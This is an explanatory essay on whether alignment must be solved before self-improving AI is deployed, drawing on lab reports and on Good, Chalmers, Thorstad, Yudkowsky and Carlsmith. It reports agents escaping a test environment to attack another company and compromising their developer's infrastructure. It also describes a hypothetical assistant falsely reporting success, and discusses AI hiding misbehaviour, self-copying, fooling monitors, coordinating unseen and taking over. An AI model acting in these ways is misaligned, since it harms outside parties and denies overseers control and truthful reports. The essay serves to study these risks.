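# Must AI Alignment Be Solved Before Self-Improving Systems Are Deployed? How Safety Progress and Capability Progress Depend on Each Other

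## What self-improvement, deployment and "solving" alignment mean

Recursive self-improvement means AI designing and building better AI, which then builds better AI still. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about the possibility in 1965, and the idea remained theoretical for half a century. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes how abruptly that changed. AI systems can now program, do mathematics and work on their own for long stretches. Several start-ups have formed around the idea, and the largest AI companies have begun to pursue it.

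Many people think that AI that can build better AI is worth having only if it does what people intend, so the problem of getting it to do so (the alignment problem) has to be solved first. People in the field disagree about this, partly because the main terms are loose. "Self-improving" can describe anything from a tool that writes a programmer's code to a machine that builds its own replacement without supervision. "Deployed" may or may not include use inside the company that made the system. "Solved" has at least four meanings, some far more demanding than others.

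### Alignment and capability

An assistant program with access to someone's email is told to get the inbox down to zero by Friday. Its capability is what it can do, whatever its aim. It can read four thousand messages, tell an invoice from a newsletter, and draft replies in the owner's style. Its alignment is whether it reliably tries to do what the owner intends, including in situations unlike its training. If the program were aligned but weak, it would sort the messages badly and ask a lot of questions. A strong but misaligned program might archive everything unread on Thursday night and report success. More capability would not fix this, and might let the program delay complaints until the following month by sending polite notes to the people whose messages it neglected.

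In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, divides alignment into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment is roughly the question "does the AI try to accomplish the goal set before it?" It includes knowing whose instructions take priority and trying to understand what people want. Value alignment is the deeper ability to hold high-level principles and act reasonably on them when instructions are unclear or conflict, when the situation is unfamiliar, or when someone is trying to manipulate the system. If another company's AI agent emails to ask for the owner's bank details, the email program can't work out how to respond from the instruction "get the inbox to zero" and has to fall back on something like values. Pachocki concedes that the boundary is blurry, because caring about a goal properly means working out the intent and values behind it, but is referring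 to value alignment when calling alignment research important in the long run.

An incident from the summer of 2026 shows the gap between the two. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke out of a testing environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Pachocki, the agents did not try to trick people into giving them access, but they crossed other boundaries, against the spirit of values that OpenAI had taught them in different settings. Some of that teaching carried over to the new situation and some did not. Pachocki calls this problem, known as generalization, the fundamental challenge of alignment. It matters for self-improvement because a system working on its own successor will necessarily meet new situations.

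### Grades of self-improvement

It helps to sort self-improvement by how much of the work people still do.

1. AI as a coding tool. People decide what to build and the AI writes some or most of the code.
2. AI running experiments that people chose. People set the question and the measure of success; the AI does the work in between, often over many rounds.
3. AI choosing the research. The AI decides which questions are worth asking, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.
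4. AI building its successor unaided. No step in making the next, better system needs a person.

Self-improvement is partial while people are still involved in the process and full when they are not. According to the published figures, the leading laboratories are well into the stage where AI runs experiments that people chose, and there are some early signs of AI choosing the research.

AI has largely taken over the coding part of the job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that by May 2026 Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly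 overstates the productivity gain because it measures lines of code, not their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people across Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. Favaro and Clark suspect this is also somewhat high.

Anthropic gives every new model the same test of experimenting toward a fixed goal. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 reached an average speed-up of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic notes in a footnote that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement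 the starting code left, and that the result does not mean real training runs go 52 times faster. On this one kind of task, with the goal set in advance, the models went from roughly level with a skilled person to far ahead in about a year.

The evidence on choosing research directions is thinner. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real working sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the human's next step was better. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic had picked those moments because the human's choice left room for improvement. On another 127 moments, where the human's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20%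 of the time. Neither figure measures how often the models would win in ordinary work. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that a model would choose better than the researchers overall only if about two-thirds of the researchers' decisions left room for improvement, which would be true only of a weak team.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, describes a similar division of labour. By its own measurements, the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced person a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In mid-August its research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour; before June, the agents' total running time was still below the humans'. Kahn described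 this as three days of research output for each human day, but that is a much larger claim, because the figure measures running time, which can include hours spent on dead ends. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

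How much all this speeds up AI progress as a whole is a separate matter. Anthropic invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about jobs of which only a part gets faster. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose AI does 80% of the work 50 times faster. The whole then speeds up about 4.6 times, and even infinitely fast AI would only bring that to 5, because the remaining fifth takes as long as ever. Anthropic has already met the effect: as Claude produced more code, human review of the code became the new bottleneck. OpenAI points to computing power as another limit, one that may tighten as others loosen.

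AI can give valuable help with many parts of AI research without yet changing the overall pace much, which may explain two statements from Google that seem to conflict. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, where "end-to-end" refers to the whole process of making a model. It said that some components were becoming automated while humans remained involved. On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was describing partial self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists to design, train and debug its successors. The situation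 may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or a chief executive explaining a fast release schedule may have used a grander term than a safety report would.

No laboratory has reported a system that builds a better successor unaided, but AI can already carry out many of the steps in sequence. In a small trial, Conitzer, working as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. From that single prompt, with no further help, the system trained a model and then tried a series of improvements, apparently with some success. The resulting model was still not very good, as one would expect given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. People disagree about whether AI can carry out these steps at the frontier and produce a successor better than itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI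 model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a split between observers who think full automation is on the way and others who see a mundane extension of existing tools.

The line between partial and full self-improvement is also less clear than the list above suggests. Conitzer asks how to classify a process in which people only supply hardware and approve each proposed step, while AI does everything else. People are formally in the loop, but they may have trouble following what is going on and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk".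 If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, reviewers seem unlikely to resist a system that understands the work far better than they do.

### Deployment begins inside the laboratory

For self-improvement, deployment is best defined as putting a system to real work, including inside the company that built it. Businesses usually use the word to mean release to customers, as OpenAI does when it writes of models "intended for deployment" that are still in training. That definition is too narrow here, because a system may help build its successor before it is released.

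A system that writes training code, prepares data or grades a new model's answers influences the new model. If that system has a flaw or an unintended aim, the harm may be done before any customer has seen either of them. A safety check at release would come after the older system had finished its work on the newer one. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* reports Clark's picture of a near future in which each version of Claude builds the next without human involvement. The company could release only some of those versions, or none, and the process would continue unchanged.

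AI companies already use new models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's chart of code output marks staff access to Mythos Preview separately from the model's later release. Harm can also occur before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of a testing environment. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it uses to run training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, might have "critical" cyberattack abilities, and moved all work with the model into more secure environments. Customers began to get access to Astra only around the start of September.

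If partial self-improvement counts as self-improvement and use inside the company counts as deployment, it is already too late to solve alignment before self-improving systems are deployed. The claim that alignment must come first can still guide a decision only if it refers to a later stage, such as full self-improvement or a degree of automation at which human approval has become a formality.

### Four meanings of "solved"

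In 2023 OpenAI set up a team with the goal of "solving alignment of superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability, within four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with a colleague, explained the plan in AXRP's episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) and gave mid-2027 as the date. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that no laboratory "has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Leike's goal concerned systems that did not exist, whereas Pachocki treats "solved" as a matter of degree and judges what is sufficient by how fast a company wants to scale.

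The most demanding sense of "solving" alignment is having a general theory that lets researchers predict from a system's training how it will act in situations it has never encountered, much as an engineer calculates what load a bridge will carry before it opens. Nobody has such a theory. Pachocki says the field lacks a satisfactory theory of generalization and seems unlikely to develop one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI.

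A method that works at any level of capability would be nearly as good, even if nobody could explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it acted. But people can only test a method on systems they already have, and Pachocki's description of current methods gives little reason to expect them to work at every level. One method rewards a model for behaviour that fits a written set of principles. It works well in the average case but can fail in situations that training did not cover. Another steers the model towards the well-behaved part of the text it learned from. This can fail when later training pushes the model hard towards difficult objectives, and the model learns to adapt its good-sounding thoughts to whatever achieves them.

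In a third, local sense, solving alignment means having a safety case for a particular system, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use. A developer can have a sound safety case for its next system without knowing how to make one for the system after that. Pachocki wants laboratories to build such cases step by step for more capable AI. OpenAI takes a similar position in its report. It says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and is proceeding on the basis that it can slow down or stop when the evidence for a particular system falls short.

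Finally, people sometimes call a problem solved when they can accept the remaining risk. Regulators approve drugs with known side effects on this basis. Whether alignment is solved in this sense depends on both the state of alignment research and what people would lose by waiting.

*An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a LessWrong commentary on Pachocki's essay, argues that the rest becomes easy if people solve alignment "in the relevant senses" and is "impossible or worse" if they do not. Much of the disagreement about self-improvement is over which senses are relevant.

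### Three views and one imagined system

The main positions define "solved" differently. On the solve-first view, people must solve alignment for systems far stronger than today's before they start self-improvement, which requires a general theory or a method that works at any level of capability. On the step-by-step view, each generation need only be aligned well enough to help make the next one safe, so developers need a sound safety case for the system at hand. On the risk-weighing view, deployment is justified once further delay would be worse than the remaining risk.

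The first two positions differ largely over which systems people have to worry about now. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue, among other things, that AI will end up with alien motivations, with disastrous results. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith grants that this would be a real problem in a system that pursued its own long-term goals extremely hard, but replies that nobody needs to build one. In Carlsmith's view, human researchers are most directly responsible for making systems of intermediate capability safe. Those systems can then help with safety, and the standard for them is lower.

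An imagined case shows how the views differ. A laboratory has a system that can do most of its research. In six months of testing, the system tried to do what staff asked in all but a few tasks, and none of the exceptions was serious. Staff also planted acts of sabotage to test their monitoring, which caught nearly all of them. Nobody knows why the training worked so well, or whether it would work on a system ten times as capable. The laboratory now wants this system to design and train its successor, with staff approving each major step.

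Someone who holds the solve-first view says no, because all the evidence is about this system and the process will produce others. Another six months of clean tests would not change their answer, since those tests would also be about this system. They would need a reason to believe that the methods will work on its successors.

A step-by-step advocate can say yes for one generation, because the evidence covers the right system in roughly the right use. The successor will need its own safety case before it does any work. Even for the current system, the answer can easily change. If the safety case relies on monitors and the system turns out to be able to tell planted sabotage from real sabotage, the case fails and the answer is no until someone repairs it.

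The risk-weigher needs more information than the description gives before answering. If staff estimate a 2% chance of catastrophe and expect another year's work to reduce it to 1%, the risk-weigher must decide whether the extra percentage point of risk is worse than a year without what the successor would bring, such as new medicines or better defences against other people's AI. Someone who takes the catastrophe to mean human extinction may well refuse to start, and so be stricter than the step-by-step advocate, who has a safety case and is ready to start. Someone who expects a careless rival to reach the same point within the year may accept the 2% risk.

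If the system instead runs through ten generations with no approvals in between, the step-by-step advocate also opposes this, but for a different reason from the solve-first camp, which is that nobody will make a safety case for the generations in the middle. If the system only writes code that people read before using it, as most laboratories already allow, a solve-first objector has to say at which grade self-improvement counts as "set going", because the solve-first view does not settle that.

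### A working group that could not agree

Even people who share a general attitude can disagree widely. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group's leader wanted a list of specific, concrete and achievable conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The others, though all sceptical, filled a spreadsheet with conditions over two sessions.

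People named a great many conditions, which hardly seemed to belong to the same subject. Some wanted society to fix its weaknesses in computer security first. Others wanted a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity and the world. One condition was that the resulting AI should not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes, and Conitzer does not think this was a joke.

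Conitzer's explanation is that the members were picturing different events. Setting aside the possibility that self-improvement fizzles out, Conitzer distinguishes three levels of outcome. At the lowest level, AI is a much more powerful version of today's, which breaks into computer systems and proves theorems far more easily but mostly stays in the digital world. At the middle level, AI acts independently in the physical world, running factories and building robots, but still reasons in terms people can follow. At the highest level, it thinks about the world in ways people cannot understand. Asking for human feedback would then be like asking a dog, which has useful opinions about dinner and the park, whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

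This account would explain why the conditions in the spreadsheet varied so widely. Fixing computer security is a sensible condition if you expect the lowest level, but too weak if you expect the highest. The evidence is one participant's reading of one group, and it doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since the member who walked out seems to have objected to having a list at all. But the group broadly agreed that self-improvement was dangerous, so differences in optimism can explain little of the variation.

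The same thing probably happens between the three views. Advocates of a step-by-step approach rely on people being able to find the flaws in a safety case. That is plausible at the two lower levels but close to meaningless at the highest, where people could not follow the argument. Conitzer notes that even Anthropic, which is not known for understating what AI could do, seems to have one of the milder outcomes in mind. Favaro and Clark write that even with full self-improvement, the pace that most people feel "will still be set by the bottlenecks", such as the years it takes to learn what a drug does. Someone who expects that can reasonably accept conditions that a believer in the highest level would find reckless, even if the two agree on how much risk is tolerable.

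Conitzer does not know how to argue that a given level is the likely one, and is unsure whether anybody has thought much about the question. Conitzer would add a condition to the spreadsheet, before all the others, that people first learn to think coherently about what they would be setting off.

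## I. J. Good's "last invention" argument and its condition

I. J. Good broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War and helped to build and run some of the first electronic computers. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, fitted the case for self-improving AI into a single paragraph. In numbered steps, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity.
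2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines even better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

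Good moves quickly from a machine that surpasses people to one that can design a machine better than itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains the reasoning. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design a better machine than any that people could design. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then that machine can design one better than itself. Its successor can do the same.

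### The missing clause

People often quote the conclusion without its condition. Chalmers ends the sentence at "make", replacing Good's comma with a full stop. So does the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), even though MIRI works on AI safety. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* keeps the condition. Good himself once left it out. In a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he writes that it is more likely than not that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it will be the last invention people need make, "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'".

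Omitting the clause does little harm to Chalmers's argument, because he is asking whether there will be an intelligence explosion, and a disobedient machine could also cause one. The omission matters more when people read the sentence as a promise, because without the clause the machine seems to benefit people simply by being intelligent.

"Last" can also mean two things. Good meant the last invention people *need* to make, because machines would then do the inventing and people would live on the results. The same machine could be the last invention people *get* to make, because machines would then control what anyone makes. James Barrat fears this second outcome in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*. An intelligence explosion could end human inventing whatever the machines' goals were, but it would end the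 need for human inventing only if the machines used their ability for people's benefit. Otherwise people would still need at least one more invention, a way to stop the machines, and would be in no position to make it.

### Asking the machine how to control it

Good expects the machine to tell people how to control it, so he does not require them to know this before they build it. A few years earlier, he had given people more responsibility for controlling the machines. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) described the same explosion and said it could end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He said the important thing was to "give them the aim of serving human beings", but he did not say how to do so.

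The 1965 version looks circular. People need a method of control because they can't yet rely on the machine, but they would have to trust the machine to supply it. A machine trying to escape control could also offer an answer about how to control it, and that answer might well be more reassuring than an honest one.

The circularity is harmless if "docile enough" means something less than full control. The machine only has to tell people honestly how to keep it under control and stay cooperative while they put the answer into practice. It does not have to share all human values or know what to do in every emergency. Similarly, a shop manager can ask a new cashier how cashiers steal. This works if the cashier is honest on that subject, whatever their other faults, and better if the manager can test the answers.

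Testing is the harder part with machines, because trying a method of control on a cooperative machine only shows that the method works on a machine that cooperates. Some other answers are easy to check even when you distrust the person who gave them. For example, finding the prime factors of a huge number is difficult, but anyone with a computer can multiply them together to see if they are right.

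Good also puts the question to a machine that is already ultraintelligent, when people are least able to spot a bad answer. Chalmers considers whether people could instead keep such a machine in a sealed virtual world until they knew it was safe. He concludes that a superintelligent machine that could talk to its makers would work out what to say to make them release it, so they would have to avoid talking to it and keep information about people out of its world. Good's plan requires talking to the machine, so sealing it off can't replace docility, and people must have some reason to trust the machine before they ask it anything.

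Asking a weaker machine for advice would be safer. Chalmers thinks people have a better chance of watching early systems without losing control of them, and suggests that systems which answer questions or do set tasks, but have no goals of their own, might be a "useful first step". He doesn't expect this restriction to last, because somebody will eventually build autonomous systems. Laboratories now hope for help with alignment from systems well short of ultraintelligence. That makes Good's condition easier to meet, but the advice would come from less capable systems and concern machines that do not exist yet.

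### Survival or extinction

Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat thinks Good had in mind the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, problems so complex that only better thinking could save people from them. Together with the clause about docility, the sentence implies that people need the machine soon, but that it will help them only if it is docile.

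Good never says that people should wait until they know how to make the machine docile. Reaching this solve-first conclusion from his argument requires two more premises: that people could not correct a disobedient machine after building it, and that delay would be safe enough to accept. Good denies the second premise in his opening sentence. In 1965, then, he believed that the machine's value depended on its docility, but not that alignment had to come first. Of the three views in the current debate, his was nearest to the risk-weighing one.

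In his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good was not very worried about rivalry. He wanted the world eventually to have a single machine, controlled by the United Nations, so that machines would not come into conflict. But if America and Russia built the first two, he thought the machines could hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to join together. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

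Good later changed his mind. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography. According to Barrat, Good wrote it in the third person, recalled his sentence about survival, and said that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that, because of international competition, people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings".

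The evidence for this is a single copy of the biography, which nobody read aloud at the ceremony. Barrat got it from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for thirty years. The IEEE Computer Society's public biography, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, does not contain the remark. Barrat is also careless with small facts, placing Good in Hut 18 at Bletchley Park when the society says Hut 8. But he quotes the passage directly, and its last line, about people building a "deus ex machina" in their own image, repeats a line from the summary of Good's 1965 paper, so it is reasonable to accept that Good wrote it. Good seems to have lost hope that people would meet his condition, but he does not withdraw the idea of an intelligence explosion or the idea that its outcome depends on control.

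### Whether intelligence would explode

Good wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but that conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. It builds one 5% more intelligent than itself, which builds one 2.5% more intelligent, and so on, with the gain halving each time. However long this continues, each machine is more intelligent than the last, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the people who built the first. If the gain had stayed at 10%, the forty-ninth machine would have been over a hundred times as intelligent as they were.

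The argument therefore needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers concedes that diminishing returns may be the most serious objection of this kind, but finds the thesis plausible. He suggests that the relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

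A machine that can design better machines also has to use that ability. Chalmers thinks an intelligence explosion is most likely to fail because people or machines don't want it, or because somebody prevents it. Good had already noticed in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

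Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is not persuaded by the example of Turing because it comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and so is little evidence about later progress. Relying on the example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

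Thorstad argues that research usually gets harder as it goes on. Drug companies got over forty approved drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip grew eighteenfold. Thorstad says AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. Chips are also approaching physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. And in chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

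The disagreement is easiest to see in a formula that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of growth in intelligence = design effort / difficulty of further improvement

Suppose that design effort rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence. If the difficulty of further improvement stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If doubling intelligence halves the difficulty, growth is faster still, and the formula gives infinite intelligence after a finite time. If doubling intelligence doubles the difficulty, intelligence grows linearly and there is no explosion. Bostrom assumes that the difficulty falls, partly because of the historical improvement in chips. Thorstad replies that the chip industry kept up that improvement only by putting in far more effort, which is evidence that the difficulty rises.

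Thorstad's case is strongest against the most dramatic versions of the explosion, in which machines end up as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Good's argument that a machine could do people's inventing for them requires less growth than that. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and allows that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. Chalmers argues that a modest gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion.

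Thorstad also challenged defenders of the explosion to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially. The length of software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person, is a better candidate than any available in 2024. Anthropic reports that its best model could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, about an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. Across the field, this length has been doubling roughly every four months, where it used to double every seven.

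This weakens Thorstad's case without refuting it. Companies also used far more computing power in those years, so improvements may still have become harder to find. Two years is a short period to extrapolate from, and Thorstad cites a 1960 model that extended the growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Chalmers points out that whether growth looks exponential depends partly on the choice of scale. The same progress is a straight line if you count doublings of task length instead of hours. The evidence makes Good's machine a practical concern, but it doesn't show that growth would continue for several more orders of magnitude.

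### What is left of the promise and the danger

Slower growth reduces both the promise and the danger, but it probably reduces the danger more. A cure is still useful if it arrives thirty years late, but if a dangerous machine develops slowly, rivals can keep up with it and people have time to react. Thorstad adds that it would be very hard for a machine without extraordinary powers to destroy humanity. Some arguments for catastrophe don't depend on an explosion, only on ordinary abilities such as hacking, making money and influencing people. Thorstad welcomes the attempt but thinks these arguments need much more detail. Thorstad also argues that a slow path may put the danger too far off to prepare for usefully, but this point is weaker now that laboratories hand so much of their research to AI.

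Slow steps outside the laboratory, such as the years it takes to learn what a drug does, mainly affect the promised benefits. Favaro and Clark, in their report for Anthropic, add that more intelligence can't bring an election forward or "turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend". In a note at the end of Good's 1962 essay, the editor had already warned that some problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time, and gave psychical research as an example.

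Suppose a new drug takes twelve years to reach patients, four for the research and eight for the trials. If a machine did the research instantly, patients would still wait eight years. Favaro and Clark think AI might make trials more productive, but some of the wait is unavoidable because people want to know how patients fare after several years. The machine could still be the last invention people need to make, but they would have to wait for much of the benefit.

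These delays slow harmful inventions less than helpful ones. Drug trials take time because people insist on finding out whether a drug is harmful, but someone making a poison can skip them. Many of the other slow steps are also safeguards, such as elections, new laws and human review of what AI writes. If machines invent faster while people check at the same speed, the checks will get worse or more work will wait to be checked. Shortages of chips, factories and electricity, however, would slow a hostile machine as well as a helpful one.

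Machines would also have to be good at nearly everything to end the need for human invention, whereas a few abilities could be enough to do great harm. Chalmers notes that a rapid increase in programming ability might not bring an equal increase in the ability to solve social problems or make peace.

Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. Chalmers suggests that if this is right, and greater intelligence brings greater rationality, an intelligence explosion might bring an explosion of morality with it. Good's condition would then be met without separate effort, removing much of the danger while keeping the benefits. Chalmers leans towards David Hume's opposite view, that a being of any intelligence can want anything at all, but he isn't certain. The chance that Kant was right is too little to rely on when being wrong could lead to extinction.

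Good's condition would still matter if no explosion ever came. A machine that invents things at a moderate pace is worth having only if people can trust it and what it makes. An explosion would leave less time to establish that trust. In his 1959 lecture, Good expected artificial brains to be of little use until they neared a critical size, so people would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt. If the transition were very short, people might have to get the first machine right, without the chance to discover that it was not docile and correct it before building a stronger one.

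## The argument that there is only one attempt

Good hoped for a long transition to very capable machines, so that people could adapt. The strongest case for solving alignment first is that any transition, long or short, contains a point after which people can no longer correct their mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call the periods on either side of this point Before and After. Yudkowsky explained in a comment on Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that people can learn from the failures they observe Before, but not from those After, when "failure kills the observer".

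According to this argument, a system that improves itself may become too capable for people to shut down or retrain. If its aims are wrong by then, people lose control permanently and probably die. Until then, people can test alignment methods only on systems too weak to cause such a loss, and methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones. So the method has to work the first time people use it on a system that could defeat them. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky (2022) wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

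*Resources for Chapter 10*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, defines the challenge as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe. They do not ask for perfection, but they think people will fail even at this, because difficult engineering normally succeeds only after several failures. Yudkowsky does not claim that alignment would be impossible with plenty of time and retries.

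### When people can no longer correct the system

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that a means of correcting errors is no help against an error that destroys it. He uses the example of NASA's Viking 1 lander, which by 1982 had been working on Mars for six years and had a battery that was wearing out. Nobody could go and fix the lander, so its designers had let it accept new software by radio. Engineers sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact.

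People correct an AI system by noticing that it misbehaves, stopping it and training it again. A system can prevent the first step by hiding its misbehaviour, and the other two by copying itself to other computers. Self-improvement makes both hiding and copying easier, because the system may be writing the software that monitors it. People may also not notice when they lose the ability to correct the system, since its capability can rise during self-improvement without anyone deciding that it should.

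Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, doubts that such a point will arrive. "We can fail at it many times and still be OK", he writes in a passage quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He argues that no model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a great deal of capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has been extremely smooth. Jan Leike, who now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, similarly argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models.

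Yudkowsky replies that smooth changes can still be too fast. France spent years building the Maginot Line and expected a German attack through the Ardennes forests to take at least three days, enough time to move troops there. The German army crossed the border smoothly, one battalion after another. France fought many battles but fell before it could use what it learned from them, so it had only one attempt at the war.

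Smooth progress helps only if people learn faster than the systems improve. The length of software tasks that AI can complete is doubling every four months, so a laboratory that took six months to understand a failure and fix its cause would by then have models that could handle tasks nearly three times as long. The fix could still help, but the laboratory would have tested it on a system it no longer used.

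Garriga-Alonso's argument also concerns a single model pulling ahead. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) calls the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying a "decisive strategic advantage", and points out that a group of systems could have it even if no member did. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single system from gaining this advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it, and that they may be able to. But people may need a superintelligent system to defend against a superintelligent hacker, and the more they rely on some AI systems to restrain others, the more they depend on those systems not joining forces.

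The systems might not need to cooperate. People would have time to recover from each attempt to seize power if the attempts came six months apart, but they could lose to many systems that acted separately within a few days, perhaps because a war had made seizing power easier. Carlsmith suggests keeping AI systems from coordinating by denying them unmonitored channels, though he expects this to be difficult with highly superintelligent ones. High capital costs and smooth progress do little to prevent these cases, since a company that can afford one capable model can run thousands of copies of it.

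### Whether misaligned aims would be fatal

Losing the ability to correct a system is a disaster only if the system then does something terrible. Carlsmith notes that sipping from a bottle of water is also a critical attempt, because if the water contains a deadly poison, you won't learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. The argument therefore depends on a reason to expect the system to have bad aims, as well as on people being unable to undo the effects.

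Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there is only one attempt because of how people train AI. In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, Josh Clymer reconstructs their argument as follows. Developers train a system on tasks they can grade, in situations where it can't do much harm. Later the system becomes far more capable and gains options that training can't have discouraged because it never had them then, such as replacing people with puppets that tell it how helpful it is. There are a great many such outcomes, and people survive in few of them.

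Clymer thinks an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the step from "many possible outcomes" to "almost certainly a bad one". Training may teach a system something general that still guides it when its options change. For example, models that learned to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also followed them in other languages and in programming. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which shaped people to have children, yet people invented contraception. Clymer replies that most people still want children, usually their own.

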